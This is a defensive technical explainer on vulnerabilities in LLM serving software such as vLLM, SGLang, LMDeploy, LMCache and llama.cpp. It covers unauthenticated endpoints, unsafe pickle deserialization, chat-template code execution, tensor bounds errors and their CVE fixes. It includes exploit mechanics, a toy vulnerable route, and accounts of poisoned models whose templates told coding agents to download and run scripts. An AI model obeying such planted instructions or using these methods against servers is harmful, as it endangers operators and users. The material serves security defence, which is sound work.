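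The key check can also read a different path from a request than the rest of the server does. NVD's *CVE-2026-48746* records such a flaw in vLLM, introduced in version 0.3.0 and fixed in 0.22.0. The check determined the path partly from a header that the client writes, according to CERT.UG, Uganda's national computer emergency team. A client could therefore make a protected path look unprotected and use the inference endpoints without a key. The security company X41 found the flaw while auditing vLLM's source code. It was made public on June 2, 2026, with a score of 9.1. Servers behind a standards-compliant reverse proxy such as nginx were safe. The fix does not affect /invocations, which needs no key by design.

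### Training functions on a public server

To support reinforcement learning, serving processes began to include functions that change the model. In vLLM 0.16.0, the route code for POST /update_weights checks that the request has an `update_info` field and passes the field's contents to the engine, but it does not check who sent the request.

Someone who completes the whole sequence of weight-transfer calls can replace the model. A failed attempt also does damage. vLLM's developers warn that if /update_weights fails, the model stays partly reloaded while /health still returns status 200, so a monitoring system that checks only /health would not detect the failure. The server is not fit to generate text again until a trainer has repeated the full update. POST /pause is simpler to misuse, since by default it aborts every running request at once.

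SGLang has two endpoints that let a client prepare a broadcast of the model's weights to other GPUs over NCCL and then start the transfer. If the operator has not configured any API keys, a stranger can use these endpoints to copy the entire model. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-15978* (2026), from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, gives this flaw a severity score of 7.5 and lists SGLang versions up to and including 0.5.15 as affected.

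INCIBE classifies the flaw as missing authentication (CWE-306), but requiring a key fully fixes it only if the key is restricted to the right people. An ordinary API key would stop strangers, but a customer with that key might still be able to copy the model. Sending out weights is a job for administrators, so the flaw also fits the description of a dangerous function meant for a limited group. According to SGLang's documentation, the server refuses weight updates unless the operator has set an administrator key. That rule may be newer than the affected versions, or may not cover sending weights out.

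### Six SGLang flaws published without a patch

The weight-copying flaw became public on July 30, 2026, in note VU#281278 from CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that coordinates responses to software flaws. The note covers six flaws that Apoorv Dayal reported in SGLang. Three let an attacker run code, one of them through the endpoint that loads weights from disk. Another lets a client read local files and contact internal services through an image address, and a fifth reveals API keys through /server_info. Most require no authentication.

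A coordinator usually contacts developers privately so that a patch is ready when a flaw becomes public. In this case, CERT/CC reported that its attempts at coordination had failed and that no patches were available. SGLang's developers had begun to replace pickle with a safer format, but the setting that lets SGLang's own processes exchange pickle data was still on by default.

When a flaw is published without a patch, attackers and operators learn of it on the same day. When the problem is an exposed function, operators can often protect themselves without a patch, because closing a route does not require new code. CERT/CC told operators to keep SGLang off untrusted networks, disable the endpoints they did not use, and turn off the pickle setting. Anyone who installs a later version should look up all six CVE numbers, since a release that fixes one flaw may leave the others.

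### Debug switches and plugins

Developers often keep risky routes behind a switch. In vLLM, setting `VLLM_SERVER_DEV_MODE` to 1 adds /collective_rpc, /server_info, routes that clear caches, and /sleep, which stops the engine from serving. vLLM's developers say operators should never use this mode in production.

The same switch turns on the weight-transfer routes. A team that trains a model by reinforcement learning needs /update_weights and therefore gets /collective_rpc as well. Such a team may run many expensive machines for days, which is production in most practical senses. The switch also turns on routes for splitting a request's work among several servers, unless the operator disables them with another option. A separate option for weight transfer, like the one vLLM has for its performance profiler, would let training teams leave /collective_rpc off.

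One of the code-execution flaws in CERT/CC's note appears only when an operator has given a port number to the dumper, SGLang's debugging tool. Operators can leave a debugging setting like this on after they finish investigating a problem.

Plugins add routes without any change to the server's own code. vLLM loads a plugin with web endpoints only if the operator names it, but the plugin can then use the engine's general method-calling function even when development mode is off. Plugin developers can limit this access by writing the engine method's name into the plugin's code, so that clients can't choose which method to call. The vLLM developers' example does this in a route that returns the configuration of the scheduler, which determines what the engine processes next.

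vLLM's developers recommend that the path of a plugin's route begin with /plugins and the plugin's name, but the API key does not protect such paths, so the plugin has to check credentials itself. The key does protect routes under /v1, but a plugin's route there might have the same path as one of vLLM's own. vLLM does not check for such conflicts, and the plugin's route takes precedence because it is added later. A faulty or malicious plugin could therefore silently replace the endpoint that handles customers' conversations. Operators can check `app.routes`, FastAPI's list of endpoints, after start-up to see what the server offers.

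### vLLM's endpoint list, route by route

The table is based on vLLM's current documentation and route code. It assumes a text-generation server whose operator has set an API key and changed nothing else. Such a server accepts connections on every network interface, which is vLLM's default when the operator doesn't specify a host.

| Route | What it runs | Key required | On by default | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
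| /v1/chat/completions | the model, on a conversation | yes | yes | consumes GPU time, but only for key holders |
| /invocations | the same inference functions as the /v1 paths | no | yes | free use of the model |
| /generative_scoring | the model, to compute probabilities for chosen tokens | no | yes | free use of the model |
| /tokenize | the tokenizer | no | yes | some processor time |
| /health | a check that the server is running | no | yes | almost none |
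| /version | a report of the installed version | no | yes | shows which known flaws may apply |
| /scale_elastic_ep | a change in the number of workers | no | yes | can interrupt the service |
| /v1/load_lora_adapter | the loader for adapters | yes | no, needs two settings | changes the model |
| /tokenizer_info | a report of the tokenizer's settings and prompt template | no | no, has its own option | reveals configuration |
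| /start_profile | PyTorch's profiler | no | no, needs a profiler setting | consumes resources |
| /checkpoint/prepare | a procedure that empties the engine so that another program can save its state | no | no, needs sleep mode | stops the service |
| /pause | the engine's `pause_generation` method | no | no, needs development mode | stops the service |
| /update_weights | the engine's `update_weights` method | no | no, needs development mode | changes or breaks the model |
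| /server_info | a detailed report of the configuration | no | no, needs development mode | reveals configuration |
| /collective_rpc | any engine method the client names | no | no, needs development mode | depends on the method; could include all five kinds |

vLLM's *Security* page lists /pause and /update_weights as available without development mode. The table instead follows the code of version 0.16.0 and the newer *Online Serving* page, which both put these routes behind that mode.

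*Security* does not list /checkpoint/prepare. After a client calls it, new requests fail until someone calls the matching restore route, while /health keeps returning status 200. vLLM does not mention a key for this route, and its path does not start with any of the protected prefixes, so the table lists it as needing no key. The similar route /sleep requires development mode, but /checkpoint/prepare requires only the option that enables sleep mode.

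The /scale_elastic_ep endpoint is for models made of many specialized parts, called experts, which the server divides among its workers. vLLM (2026) introduced the feature so that operators could match the number of workers to demand with a single call instead of restarting the server. A stranger's call could do the most harm where experts are divided among workers this way, and may do nothing on a small server with one worker.

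### The defence that risky routes are off by default

vLLM's developers could reply that the worst routes in the table are off by default and that the documentation warns against turning them on. For an operator who only serves text, this is a good answer for /collective_rpc, /server_info, /pause and /update_weights. Nobody can call a route that the server has not created. CWE-749 concerns dangerous functions without proper restriction, and leaving a function out until the operator asks for it is a restriction. The adapter loader, the profiler and /tokenizer_info also need a deliberate choice by the operator. The answer is weaker for training teams, who have to turn on development mode to do their work.

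The reply does not cover /invocations, /generative_scoring or /scale_elastic_ep, which are on by default and need no key. They cannot run an attacker's code, so the objection is right about the most serious danger, but they can cost the operator money and interrupt the service. Documentation is a poor safeguard because an operator who sets a key and then sends a request without it to /v1/chat/completions will see the server refuse, and will probably conclude that the model is protected. Only someone who has read the endpoint list would think to try /invocations.

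Documentation can also be wrong. TorchServe's described an open port as private, so operators who believed it left the port exposed. If vLLM's *Security* page lists /pause as open on a version where it is closed, operators who believe it will harmlessly block a route that does not exist. The page's omission of /checkpoint/prepare is more serious, because an operator who blocks every dangerous route it lists will still miss that one. A reverse proxy that forwards only approved paths avoids this problem because it also blocks routes the operator doesn't know about.

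## Arguments that carry code inside JSON

A reverse proxy that approves requests by path normally forwards the rest of the request unchanged, so the server must handle whatever arguments the client sent. The most dangerous arguments contain code. JSON cannot express a function call, so an attacker's code can run only if the server does more with a value than parse it.

### A string that holds an object

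If a client sends the name of a dangerous function in JSON, the server receives only text, because a JSON parser never looks up names in the program or imports modules.

This safety makes JSON a poor fit for large tensors. A weight such as −0.012345679 takes 4 bytes in memory as a 32-bit number, but 13 characters in a JSON array, counting the comma. Seven billion such weights would grow from 28 gigabytes to 91. The array also does not record the number type, and JSON has no notation for most Python objects. Developers therefore often put the raw bytes in a JSON string using base64, which writes every three bytes as four characters and would bring the same weights to about 37 gigabytes.

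A developer could add such a route to the toy service:

```python
import base64, pickle

@app.post("/set_weights")
async def set_weights(request: Request):
    body = await request.json()
    weights = pickle.loads(base64.b64decode(body["weights"]))
    model.load_state_dict(weights)
    return {"status": "loaded"}
```

Here `request.json()` produces a string, `base64.b64decode` turns the string into bytes, and `pickle.loads` turns the bytes into a Python object. The JSON and base64 decoders only copy data, but `pickle.loads` can call functions. Checking that `weights` is a string doesn't help, because a malicious pickle encoded in base64 is also a string.

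### How pickle rebuilds an object

Pickle is Python's own format for storing objects. As CERT/CC explains, a pickle contains both data and instructions for rebuilding the object, and Python carries out the instructions as it reads. The reader is a small stack machine. It goes through the instructions in order and keeps its intermediate results in a pile, adding to the top and taking from the top. To rebuild the complex number 1 + 2i, it does roughly this:

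1. Put the text `builtins` on the pile, then the text `complex`.
2. Take both off, find the function `complex` in the module `builtins`, and put the function on the pile.
3. Put the numbers 1.0 and 2.0 on the pile.
4. Combine the two numbers into one group of arguments.
5. Take off the arguments and the function, call the function with the arguments, and put the result on the pile.
6. Stop and return the result.

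Whoever wrote the pickle chose the names in step 1 and the numbers in step 3. A pickle can call any function that Python can import, including functions that delete files or start programs, in the same way that it calls `complex`. The machine has no loops or conditions, but a single call can start a program that has both.

The call in step 5 happens while `pickle.loads` is still running, so inspecting the finished object is too late to prevent harm. According to VulnCheck's *LMDeploy Remote Code Execution via Unsafe Pickle Deserialization*, LMDeploy, another server for language models, checked that each object from another machine had the expected type, but only after unpickling it. Versions from 0.9.2 up to the fix in 0.16.0 have this flaw, which has a severity score of 9.3.

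Pickle handles almost any Python object without a written definition of the data, which suits code that changes every week. LMSYS's *Announcing SGLang v1.0* (2026) acknowledges that the project put speed of development ahead of stable interfaces for most of its first 150 releases. This may help explain why so many parts of SGLang use pickle.

### Three SGLang endpoints

SGLang's POST /update_weights_from_tensor had the same design as the toy's /set_weights. Its JSON body included `serialized_named_tensors`, a list of strings that each held a pickle in base64, according to VulDB's *Submit #635919*, the original report of the flaw. An attacker who could reach the endpoint could run code without logging in. The flaw became public as CVE-2025-10164 on September 9, 2025, with a working exploit. SGLang's developers had not answered an earlier private report. GitLab's *CVE-2025-10164* (2025) lists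 the flaw as fixed in version 0.5.4.

GitLab gives the flaw a severity score of 7.3 because it rates the impact on confidentiality, integrity and availability as low. Those ratings seem too low for a flaw that lets an attacker run any code. Rating all three impacts as high would raise the score to 9.8.

Python lets developers replace step 2 above, where a name becomes a function, with code that refuses certain names. SGLang's restricted unpickler, `SafeUnpickler`, accepts names from approved families of modules, except for functions that its developers know to be dangerous, such as those that run operating-system commands. In July 2026, CERT/CC reported that the list of forbidden functions was incomplete. An attacker could run commands without a login by sending a base64 pickle that got past the list to `POST /load_lora_adapter_from_tensors`, which loads an adapter. The pickle was wrapped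 in the same kind of way as the year before, but sent to a different endpoint. OSV's *CVE-2026-15969* (2026) scores this flaw at 9.8.

The third endpoint, POST /update_weights_from_disk, receives the name of a model rather than a pickle, and SGLang may load that model's weights from a Hugging Face repository. For weight files in the older `.bin` format, SGLang could fall back to calling `torch.load` with `weights_only=False`, which turns off PyTorch's restricted mode and allows any pickle (CVE-2026-15976). If such a fallback runs whenever restricted mode rejects a file, it undoes the protection completely, because a malicious file can trigger it by containing something forbidden.

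CERT/CC's note, last updated on the day it appeared, lists no fixed version for the adapter flaw or the fallback. SGLang 1.0.0 came out on December 4, 2026. According to PyTorchKR's *SGLang v1.0.0 공개* (2026), a guide from a Korean PyTorch forum, operators who want to update weights or load adapters must now start the server with an administrator key. This blocks anyone without the key from all three endpoints. But someone with the key can still send a pickle that does as much as before, and a training program that updates weights has to store the key. Anyone who breaks into the training program could then also run code on the inference server, unless SGLang stops unpickling what that program sends.

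### Why forbidding functions fails

A denylist of functions works only if it includes every function that an attacker could misuse, in every package on the server. With PyTorch installed, a pickle can reference many thousands of functions. Few of them run commands directly, but some load files, import other modules, or call whatever function they receive as an argument. Installing a plugin also adds functions that SGLang's developers have never seen.

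Testing can't show that the blocklist is complete, because a test with known attacks shows only that the list stops those attacks. The next researcher will look for a function that nobody has tried. Developers can add each newly discovered function to the list, but attackers can still try the same method with other functions.

An allowlist avoids this problem, since a function that nobody has considered stays out of reach. Its developer still has to establish several things, though:

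- Each entry permits one function or class, not a whole module. `SafeUnpickler` has an allowlist of module families, but inside an approved family every function is available unless the denylist names it. There it works as a denylist.
- Each permitted function is harmless with any arguments. Legitimate pickles may only ever call a function with a shape and a number type, but an attacker's pickle can pass it anything.
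- The permitted functions are harmless in sequence, because the result of one call can become an argument of the next.
- The code behind the permitted functions handles malformed data without corrupting memory.

These conditions are realistic for a list of ten functions that build tensors, but probably not for a list that must cover every object a large server passes between its processes. Developers of such a server would do better to define a format for the data.

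### One socket pattern in many projects

Most of these objects never pass through the HTTP port. Servers also pickle data that their own processes exchange, often through ZeroMQ, a library for sending messages over sockets. Its Python version has a function, `recv_pyobj()`, that waits for a message and unpickles it.

In 2024, Oligo Security found that Meta's Llama Stack, a set of tools for building applications on Meta's models, used `recv_pyobj()` on a network socket with no authentication. It then found nearly identical code in vLLM, SGLang, NVIDIA's TensorRT-LLM and Modular's Max Server, and called the pattern ShadowMQ. The developers had copied files from one another. The vulnerable file in SGLang began with the comment "Adapted from vLLM", and Modular had borrowed from both vLLM and SGLang.

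The projects fixed the flaw in different ways:

| Project | Flaw | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Stack | CVE-2024-50050 | replaced pickle with a format based on JSON |
| vLLM | CVE-2025-30165 | made a new engine without the unsafe code the default |
| TensorRT-LLM | CVE-2025-23254 | added HMAC validation |
| Max Server | CVE-2025-60455 | replaced pickle with MessagePack, a binary relative of JSON |

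An HMAC is an authentication code that the sender computes from the message and a secret key. A receiver with the same key can reject any message whose HMAC is wrong, provided it checks before unpickling. Anyone who has the key can still send a pickle that runs arbitrary code, so HMAC is a reasonable defence between processes that already have the same authority, but a poor one if many machines hold the key.

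Oligo Security judged SGLang's repairs incomplete, and researchers kept finding the same pattern in its code. In March 2026, CERT/CC published two more unprotected sockets, one in SGLang's module for generating images and other media and one in a feature that runs encoders separately from the main model. Orca Security, which found them, reported at the time that the developers had not responded. Version 0.5.10 fixed both. In July, INCIBE's *CVE-2026-14890* (2026) recorded another unprotected socket in a backup system for models whose experts are divided among several workers. Each socket opens only when the operator turns on the feature that needs it.

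The pattern has also appeared in projects outside Oligo Security's original list. OSV's *CVE-2026-63767* (2026) describes it in KTransformers, another program that runs large language models. The socket listened on every network interface, and the developers have since fixed the flaw in the source code. AITER, AMD's library of fast routines for its GPUs, had the flaw in code that broadcasts messages to many workers. According to Averlon's *CVE-2026-49121*, a single malicious message could run code on all the remote workers at once. AITER's file has the same name as the corresponding file in vLLM, `shm_broadcast.py`, which suggests that this is another copy.

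Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-76850* (2026) explains that the body of an HTTP request to LMDeploy's public port specified which machine its internal socket connected to, and LMDeploy then unpickled what that machine sent. A firewall that blocks incoming connections to internal sockets does not prevent this, because the server opens the connection itself. An operator would also have to restrict the server's outgoing connections or block the endpoint.

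### A safe format with pickle inside

LMCache stores a model's intermediate results in a KV cache that servers such as vLLM can share. Its multiprocess mode runs the cache as a separate server, which workers contact through ZeroMQ. The messages were in MessagePack, a format that can represent numbers, text, lists and raw bytes but, like JSON, cannot call a function.

MessagePack also has extension types, which are blocks of bytes labeled with a number. Each application decides what to do with the bytes for each number. LMCache passed the bytes of one extension type to pickle. *Unpatched Critical LMCache Flaw Lets Unauthenticated Attackers Run Code Remotely* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that it did so while reading a message's arguments, before checking the message's type. A stranger could therefore run code by sending one message. A reviewer who noted only that LMCache used MessagePack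 would have missed the flaw.

By default, the server accepted connections only from its own machine. But LMCache's example configuration for Kubernetes, a system for running software across many machines, made it listen on every network interface. The official container images also ran it as root, the account with the most privileges. JFrog, a software security company, disclosed the flaw on October 7, 2026, with a severity score of 9.8. No patch was available at the time.

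Version 0.5.6 patched the flaw nine days later. According to OffSeq's *LMCache* (2026), it removes pickle, accepts only a fixed list of data types in its MessagePack messages, keeps the example deployments on the local machine, and no longer runs its containers as root. OffSeq classifies the flaw as missing authentication, but none of these changes adds a login. Anyone who can reach the port may still be able to send valid commands, so operators should keep it private even after upgrading.

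### Loading a model by name

GPT-SoVITS, a program that imitates voices and reads text aloud, has the simplest version of the toy's `/load_weights`. OSV's *CVE-2025-49840* (2025) describes a flaw from July 2025 in which the server took the file path chosen from a drop-down menu of models on its web page and passed it to `torch.load`. The menu didn't restrict what a program could send, so a client could name another file that the server could read. OSV's record lists no patched version.

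On November 30, 2026, a similar flaw became public in the program's /set_model endpoint (CVE-2026-140281). It lets a client who has not logged in make the server unpickle untrusted data, according to OffSeq's *CVE-2026-140281* (2026). The flaw scores 9.2 in the newest version of CVSS and 8.1 in the previous one. Both scores are based on an attack being complicated, and the 9.2 is also based on it working only under certain conditions. One likely condition is that the attacker must first put a malicious file where the server can read it. OffSeq knew of no attacks when the flaw was published. Operators should keep the endpoint off public networks unless they have confirmed that their version contains a fix.

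### Text that the server evaluates

A server can also run code that arrives as ordinary text, without pickle or base64. The most common example is a chat template, a short script in the Jinja language that arranges a conversation into the exact text format a model requires, with markers to show who is speaking. Each model needs its own template, so it usually comes in the model's files.

SGLang's reranking endpoint, /v1/rerank, ran chat templates without a sandbox, so nothing limited what their code could reach in the surrounding program. CERT/CC's *SGLang is vulnerable to remote code execution when rendering chat templates* describes how an attacker could publish a model with a malicious template and wait for someone to load it in SGLang. The next suitable request to /v1/rerank would then run the attacker's Python code (CVE-2026-5760). That request could come from an innocent customer and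 contain nothing unusual, so checking the JSON would not prevent the attack.

CERT/CC published the flaw on April 20, 2026, without a patch or a reply from the developers. Wiz's *CVE-2026-5760* lists versions before 0.5.11 as affected and gives the flaw a severity score of 9.8. That score assumes no user interaction, although the operator has to choose and load the malicious model. Counting that step, as the score for the PyTorch flaw CVE-2026-24747 does, would lower the score to 8.8.

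CERT/CC recommended `ImmutableSandboxedEnvironment`, a version of Jinja that restricts what a template can reach. Jinja's developers have had to fix flaws that let templates escape this sandbox too, such as CVE-2025-27516, so operators need a current version. Even a perfect sandbox protects only the server. ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026) reports on five malicious models, downloaded 2,428 times in total, that researchers at malspark found in November 2026. In two of these models, the template made every reply begin with a command that would install malware on the user's computer. The templates of the other three told coding agents to download and run a script. All five templates only wrote text, as templates are meant to, and the damage occurred when a person or an agent ran the command.

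If the port of SGLang's dumper is open, a client can send it a filter, which SGLang evaluates as a Python expression in its own sandbox. According to OffSeq's *CVE-2026-111391* (2026), an attacker can escape this sandbox without a login in versions 0.5.10 to 0.5.22, and the attacker's code runs the next time the model processes something. CERT/CC had reported a sandbox escape in the same tool in July as CVE-2026-15971, so the two records may describe the same weakness. Python has no reliable way to confine an expression evaluated in the same process. A filter that only needs to compare a few fields could instead be a JSON object with a field name, an operator from a short list and a value.

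The text can also come from the model. With tool calling, a language model can have a program run a function, such as a weather search. The model generates the function's name and arguments as text, and the server converts them into structured data for the client. vLLM's parser for Qwen3-Coder, a programming model, tried to convert each argument to the right type. According to Miggo's *CVE-2025-9141*, if the type was not a standard one and the value could not be read as JSON, the parser passed the value to `eval()`, which runs text as Python.

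To exploit the flaw, an attacker would write a prompt that leads the model to produce a tool call containing code. The attack works only if the operator has turned on tool calling and selected this parser, and if the argument's type is missing or unknown to the parser, according to CIRCL's *GHSA-79j6-g2m3-jgfw*. The flaw appeared in vLLM 0.10.0, and version 0.10.1.1 fixed it.

Red Hat's *CVE-2025-9141* rates the flaw as important, not critical, on the grounds that an attacker needs valid login credentials. Whether an attacker needs credentials depends on the operator, since anyone can send the prompt to a vLLM server that doesn't require an API key.

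Whoever writes the prompt can strongly influence the model's output, so a parser should treat that output like text from the client. The developers of this parser may have thought of it as the server's own data. If a parser must accept values in Python's notation, it can use `ast.literal_eval`, which reads numbers, strings, lists and similar values but does not call functions. A very long or deeply nested value can still crash the parser, so it also needs a size limit.

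### Safer formats and their limits

The formats that can replace unrestricted pickle differ in what they can hold and in what the server still has to check.

| Format | What it can hold | What remains to check |
|---|---|---|
| JSON arrays | numbers, text and nested lists | size, shape and number type |
| MessagePack | the same, plus raw bytes and extension types | what the server does with each extension type |
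| safetensors | named tensors | that the header matches the data |
| PyTorch's `weights_only` mode | tensors and a limited set of Python objects | the PyTorch version, and any fallback to full pickle |

JSON arrays are the simplest choice for model inputs, which are usually small. KServe's protocol adds the shape and number type that a bare array lacks. Arrays of weights are too large for this, but a server can keep weights out of the request, as vLLM's weight transfer does.

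safetensors is a file format from Hugging Face for storing weights. A file begins with the length of its header. The header is a JSON object that gives the name, number type, shape and position of each tensor, and the rest of the file is raw numbers. To load the file, a program copies numbers into memory and calls nothing that the file names. The reader must still check that the positions lie inside the file and that each tensor's size matches its shape.

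A safetensors file holds only tensors, so a model's configuration, tokenizer and chat template must come in other files. An operator who accepts only safetensors weights can therefore still load a malicious template. Some models also come with their own Python code, which a server may run if the operator allows it. The format also does not show whether the weights are the right ones.

PyTorch's `weights_only` mode is for people who have to keep using older weight files. It reads pickles with its own reader, which carries out a limited set of instructions and calls only functions on an allowlist. SentinelOne's *CVE-2025-49838* recommends the mode to fix a related flaw in GPT-SoVITS, along with restricting the loader to a trusted folder and checking each file's signature. The extra measures are worth having because the mode has failed before. Before PyTorch 2.6.0, an attacker could run code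 through a file loaded with `weights_only=True` (CVE-2025-32434), and the memory flaw CVE-2026-24747 was found later. A program can also turn the mode off, as SGLang's fallback did.

Developers can convert old weight files to safetensors once, on an isolated machine with no passwords or network access, and let the server load only the converted copies. The server then never has to open a pickle, and a malicious file can at worst damage the machine that converts it. The converted file may still contain numbers that the server cannot handle safely. In vLLM, a client could crash the server with a prompt-embedding tensor that contained no code and passed PyTorch's restricted mode.

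## Well-formed arguments with harmful values

A server can fail on the values a client sends even if it never runs the client's code. The tensor that could crash vLLM, for example, contained only numbers.

### Syntax, type and meaning

A server can check an argument at three levels. A syntax check establishes that the body is JSON at all. A type check establishes that each field holds the right kind of value, such as a list of numbers. A check of meaning establishes that the function behind the endpoint can handle this particular value, given its shape, its size and any positions it refers to. The toy service's model takes three numbers, so requests to POST /predict would fare as follows:

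| Body | Syntax | Type | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| `{"inputs": [1.0, 2.0` | fails | | |
| `{"inputs": "three"}` | passes | fails | |
| `{"inputs": [1.0, 2.0]}` | passes | passes | fails, one number short |
| `{"inputs": [1.0, 2.0, 3.0]}` | passes | passes | passes |

The JSON parser checks syntax. To check types, developers usually write a schema that lists the fields a request may have and the type of each, and FastAPI can check every request against it automatically. A schema can also set limits, such as a maximum length, but only if the developer thinks to add them, and the server works in ordinary tests without them.

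PyTorch itself rejects some well-formed but invalid arguments. It can't multiply two numbers by three weights, so the third request in the table ends in a harmless error. But it will process ten million rows of three numbers because that calculation is valid, however much of the server's resources it uses.

### An integer with no maximum

According to Corgea's *vLLM*, which reprints the developers' advisory, vLLM's schema declared `n`, the number of answers per prompt, as an integer but set no maximum. A later check rejected values below 1 but had no upper limit either.

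The engine then made `n` copies of the request, one for each answer, in a loop on the same thread that handled every connection. A single request with an enormous `n` stopped the server from responding to everyone, including the monitoring systems that check whether it is running. Its memory use grew by gigabytes per second until the operating system killed the process (CVE-2026-34756).

vLLM's developers responded with the cap of 16,384, which is still generous. If each answer may run to 1,000 tokens, one request at the cap asks for about 16 million tokens. With the lower limit of 64 that the developers suggest for public servers, it asks for 64,000. The cost depends on the number of answers multiplied by their length, so a server that limits each field separately has to choose limits that are safe when a client sets both to the maximum. It could instead limit the product, which would allow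 many short answers or a few long ones.

### A tensor that wrote outside its memory

A language model begins by replacing each token of a prompt with an embedding, a list of perhaps 4,096 numbers. vLLM can let clients send embeddings in place of text. The client saves them as a PyTorch tensor and sends the bytes as a base64 string in JSON.

Embeddings take up much more room than text, so vLLM also accepts sparse tensors. A sparse tensor records its shape and only its nonzero entries, each with its position. Suppose a table has four rows and four columns, numbered from 0, and its only nonzero entry is a 7 in row 3, column 2. To turn it into an ordinary, dense tensor, a program sets aside 16 places in memory, fills them with zeros, and writes the 7 at place 3 × 4 + 2 = 14. If the position were row 9, column 2, the formula would give place 38, outside the 16. A program that doesn't check the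 position would overwrite whatever the server keeps there.

vLLM's code for loading embeddings, which Miggo's *CVE-2025-62164* reproduces, did the following:

1. It decoded the base64 string and loaded the tensor with `torch.load` in restricted mode, so no pickle could run code.
2. It checked that the result was a tensor and had one of three floating-point number types.
3. It called `to_dense()` to convert the tensor.

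The second step is a type check, and nothing checked the positions before the conversion. According to NVD's *CVE-2025-62164 Detail*, a malicious tensor could therefore make the server write outside the memory set aside for it, which could crash vLLM and might let the attacker run code. The attacker supplies both the position and the value, so GitLab's *CVE-2025-62164* (2025) lists "write-what-where" among the flaw's weakness classes. The severity score of 8.8 assumes an attacker with an ordinary user's access, which any paying customer would have.

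The affected versions begin with vLLM 0.10.2, which was probably the first release to use PyTorch 2.8. Before PyTorch 2.8.0, `torch.load` automatically checked sparse tensors in restricted mode, according to the advisory in Miggo. From that version on, programs had to enable the check.

Another advisory from vLLM's developers, GCVE's *GHSA-MCMC-2M55-J8JJ* (2026), dates the change to about PyTorch 2.0 and says PyTorch leaves the checks off for performance. The two dates probably refer to different functions. According to PyTorch's *torch.sparse.check_sparse_tensor_invariants*, the checks are off by default in the functions that build sparse tensors, while `torch.load` seems to have kept its own check for longer.

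A library default can therefore change while an endpoint's own code stays the same. PyTorch's list of backwards-incompatible changes in version 2.8.0 does not mention sparse tensors, so a developer who read it before upgrading would have had no warning. Developers can explicitly turn on the checks they need, even where the library already makes them. Before every library upgrade, they can also test that the server refuses a tensor with an invalid position.

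### Three repairs for one flaw

vLLM 0.11.1, the official fix, only switched prompt embeddings off by default. As NVD's *CVE-2026-56340* (2026) records, the missing check was still missing, and it affected embeddings of images and other media too. Anyone who turned the feature back on remained vulnerable until version 0.13.0.

The developers then turned on PyTorch's sparse checks around the call to `torch.load`, as vLLM's loader still does. In August 2026, OSV's *CVE-2026-73557* (2026) described a way around this fix too. The setting that controls the checks applies to the whole process. The loader saves the current setting, turns the checks on, loads the tensor and restores the setting. If two loads overlap, the one that finishes first can turn the checks off while the other is still running. A single client could cause this overlap, because one chat request can contain several embeddings,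 which vLLM loads at the same time.

Version 0.26.0 fixed this third flaw, which has a score of 6.3. Operators who accept prompt embeddings need at least that version, and others can leave the feature off.

### A tiny request for 360 gigabytes

A sparse tensor can do harm even if every position in it is valid, because the client also declares its shape. Suppose a client declares 300,000 rows and 300,000 columns of 4-byte numbers and includes only one entry. The dense tensor needs

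300,000 × 300,000 × 4 bytes = 360,000,000,000 bytes,

or 360 GB, which is more memory than many servers have. The request itself can be tiny. vLLM's developers warn that a payload of a few hundred bytes can expand into hundreds of gibibytes (1 GiB is 2³⁰ bytes, about 7 percent more than a gigabyte). PyTorch's sparse checks don't help here, since they would find nothing wrong with the tensor.

vLLM now works out the dense size from the declared shape before it calls `to_dense()`, and by default it rejects anything over 2 GiB. That is 2,147,483,648 bytes, or 536,870,912 numbers of 4 bytes each. For a model whose embeddings are 4,096 numbers wide, the cap admits 131,072 positions. Meta's Llama 3.1 8B has that width and accepts prompts of up to 131,072 tokens, so the default leaves just enough room for its longest prompt.

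A check on the width would reject the 300,000-column tensor even sooner, as no model with a width of 4,096 can use it. NVIDIA's *Prompt Embeddings*, a guide to the feature in the company's Dynamo serving software, lists an error for embeddings of the wrong width and another for payloads over 10 MB. A 10 MB dense tensor with a width of 4,096 holds only about 600 positions, so the size limit is strict for honest clients who send tensors in this form. The size limit alone would not stop a sparse tensor of a few hundred bytes, so a server needs to limit both the payload it receives and the tensor it builds from that payload.

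vLLM's cap applies to each payload, not to the server as a whole. If 64 clients each send a tensor that just fits, the server needs 128 GiB for them at once.

Compressed images and recordings expand in the same way. vLLM rejects images of more than about 179 million pixels, which would take up 537 MB at three bytes per pixel, before allocating memory for them. It also limits audio to 600 seconds, but it calculates the duration by dividing the number of samples by the sample rate in the file's header, which the client can falsify. If the stated rate is 100 times too high, a ten-hour recording appears to last six minutes. vLLM therefore also limits decoded audio to 256 MiB, regardless of its stated duration. Setting any of these limits to 0 disables it rather than blocking all such input.

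LMDeploy still lacked a limit of this kind in late 2026. According to OffSeq's record (2026), anyone who could reach the `/distserve/connection_warmup` endpoint of its proxy could exhaust the server's memory without logging in (CVE-2026-137657). The flaw became public on November 26, 2026, and scored 8.7 in the newest version of CVSS and 7.5 in the previous one. Both scores reflect only the loss of service. As of the next day, OffSeq knew of no attacks. Operators should block outside access to the endpoint unless they have confirmed that a version later than 0.18.0 fixes the flaw.

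### Zero and negative numbers

llama.cpp has an optional component, the RPC server, that spreads a model's work over several machines. It uses a binary protocol instead of JSON, but its arguments need the same checks of meaning. When a client asks it to copy one tensor into another, the server should first check that the destination lies inside the right block of memory. Builds b11450 to b12657 skipped that check if the destination tensor had zero elements, as Faisal (2026), in *Critical llama.cpp Flaw Lets Attackers Run Code on AI Servers*, reports.

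The exception was unsafe because the copy still went ahead, even though a tensor with no elements takes up no room. The client could direct the copy to an address of its choice, which could crash the server or let an attacker run code. The port requires no login. VulnCheck disclosed the flaw, CVE-2026-137567, on November 26, 2026, two days after build b12658 fixed it. It scores 9.8 on CVSS, or 9.3 in the newest version according to ThreatRoundup's *CVE-2026-137567* (2026), and neither source reported any known attacks.

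The same component had nearly the same flaw before. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-34159 Detail*, before build b8492 the server skipped all bounds checks for a tensor if the field that should identify the tensor's buffer was 0, which let an attacker read and write the server's memory. llama.cpp's documentation calls the RPC server "fragile and insecure" and warns against running it on an open network. Faisal points out that people who run it on an internal network often don't realize how broad that network is.

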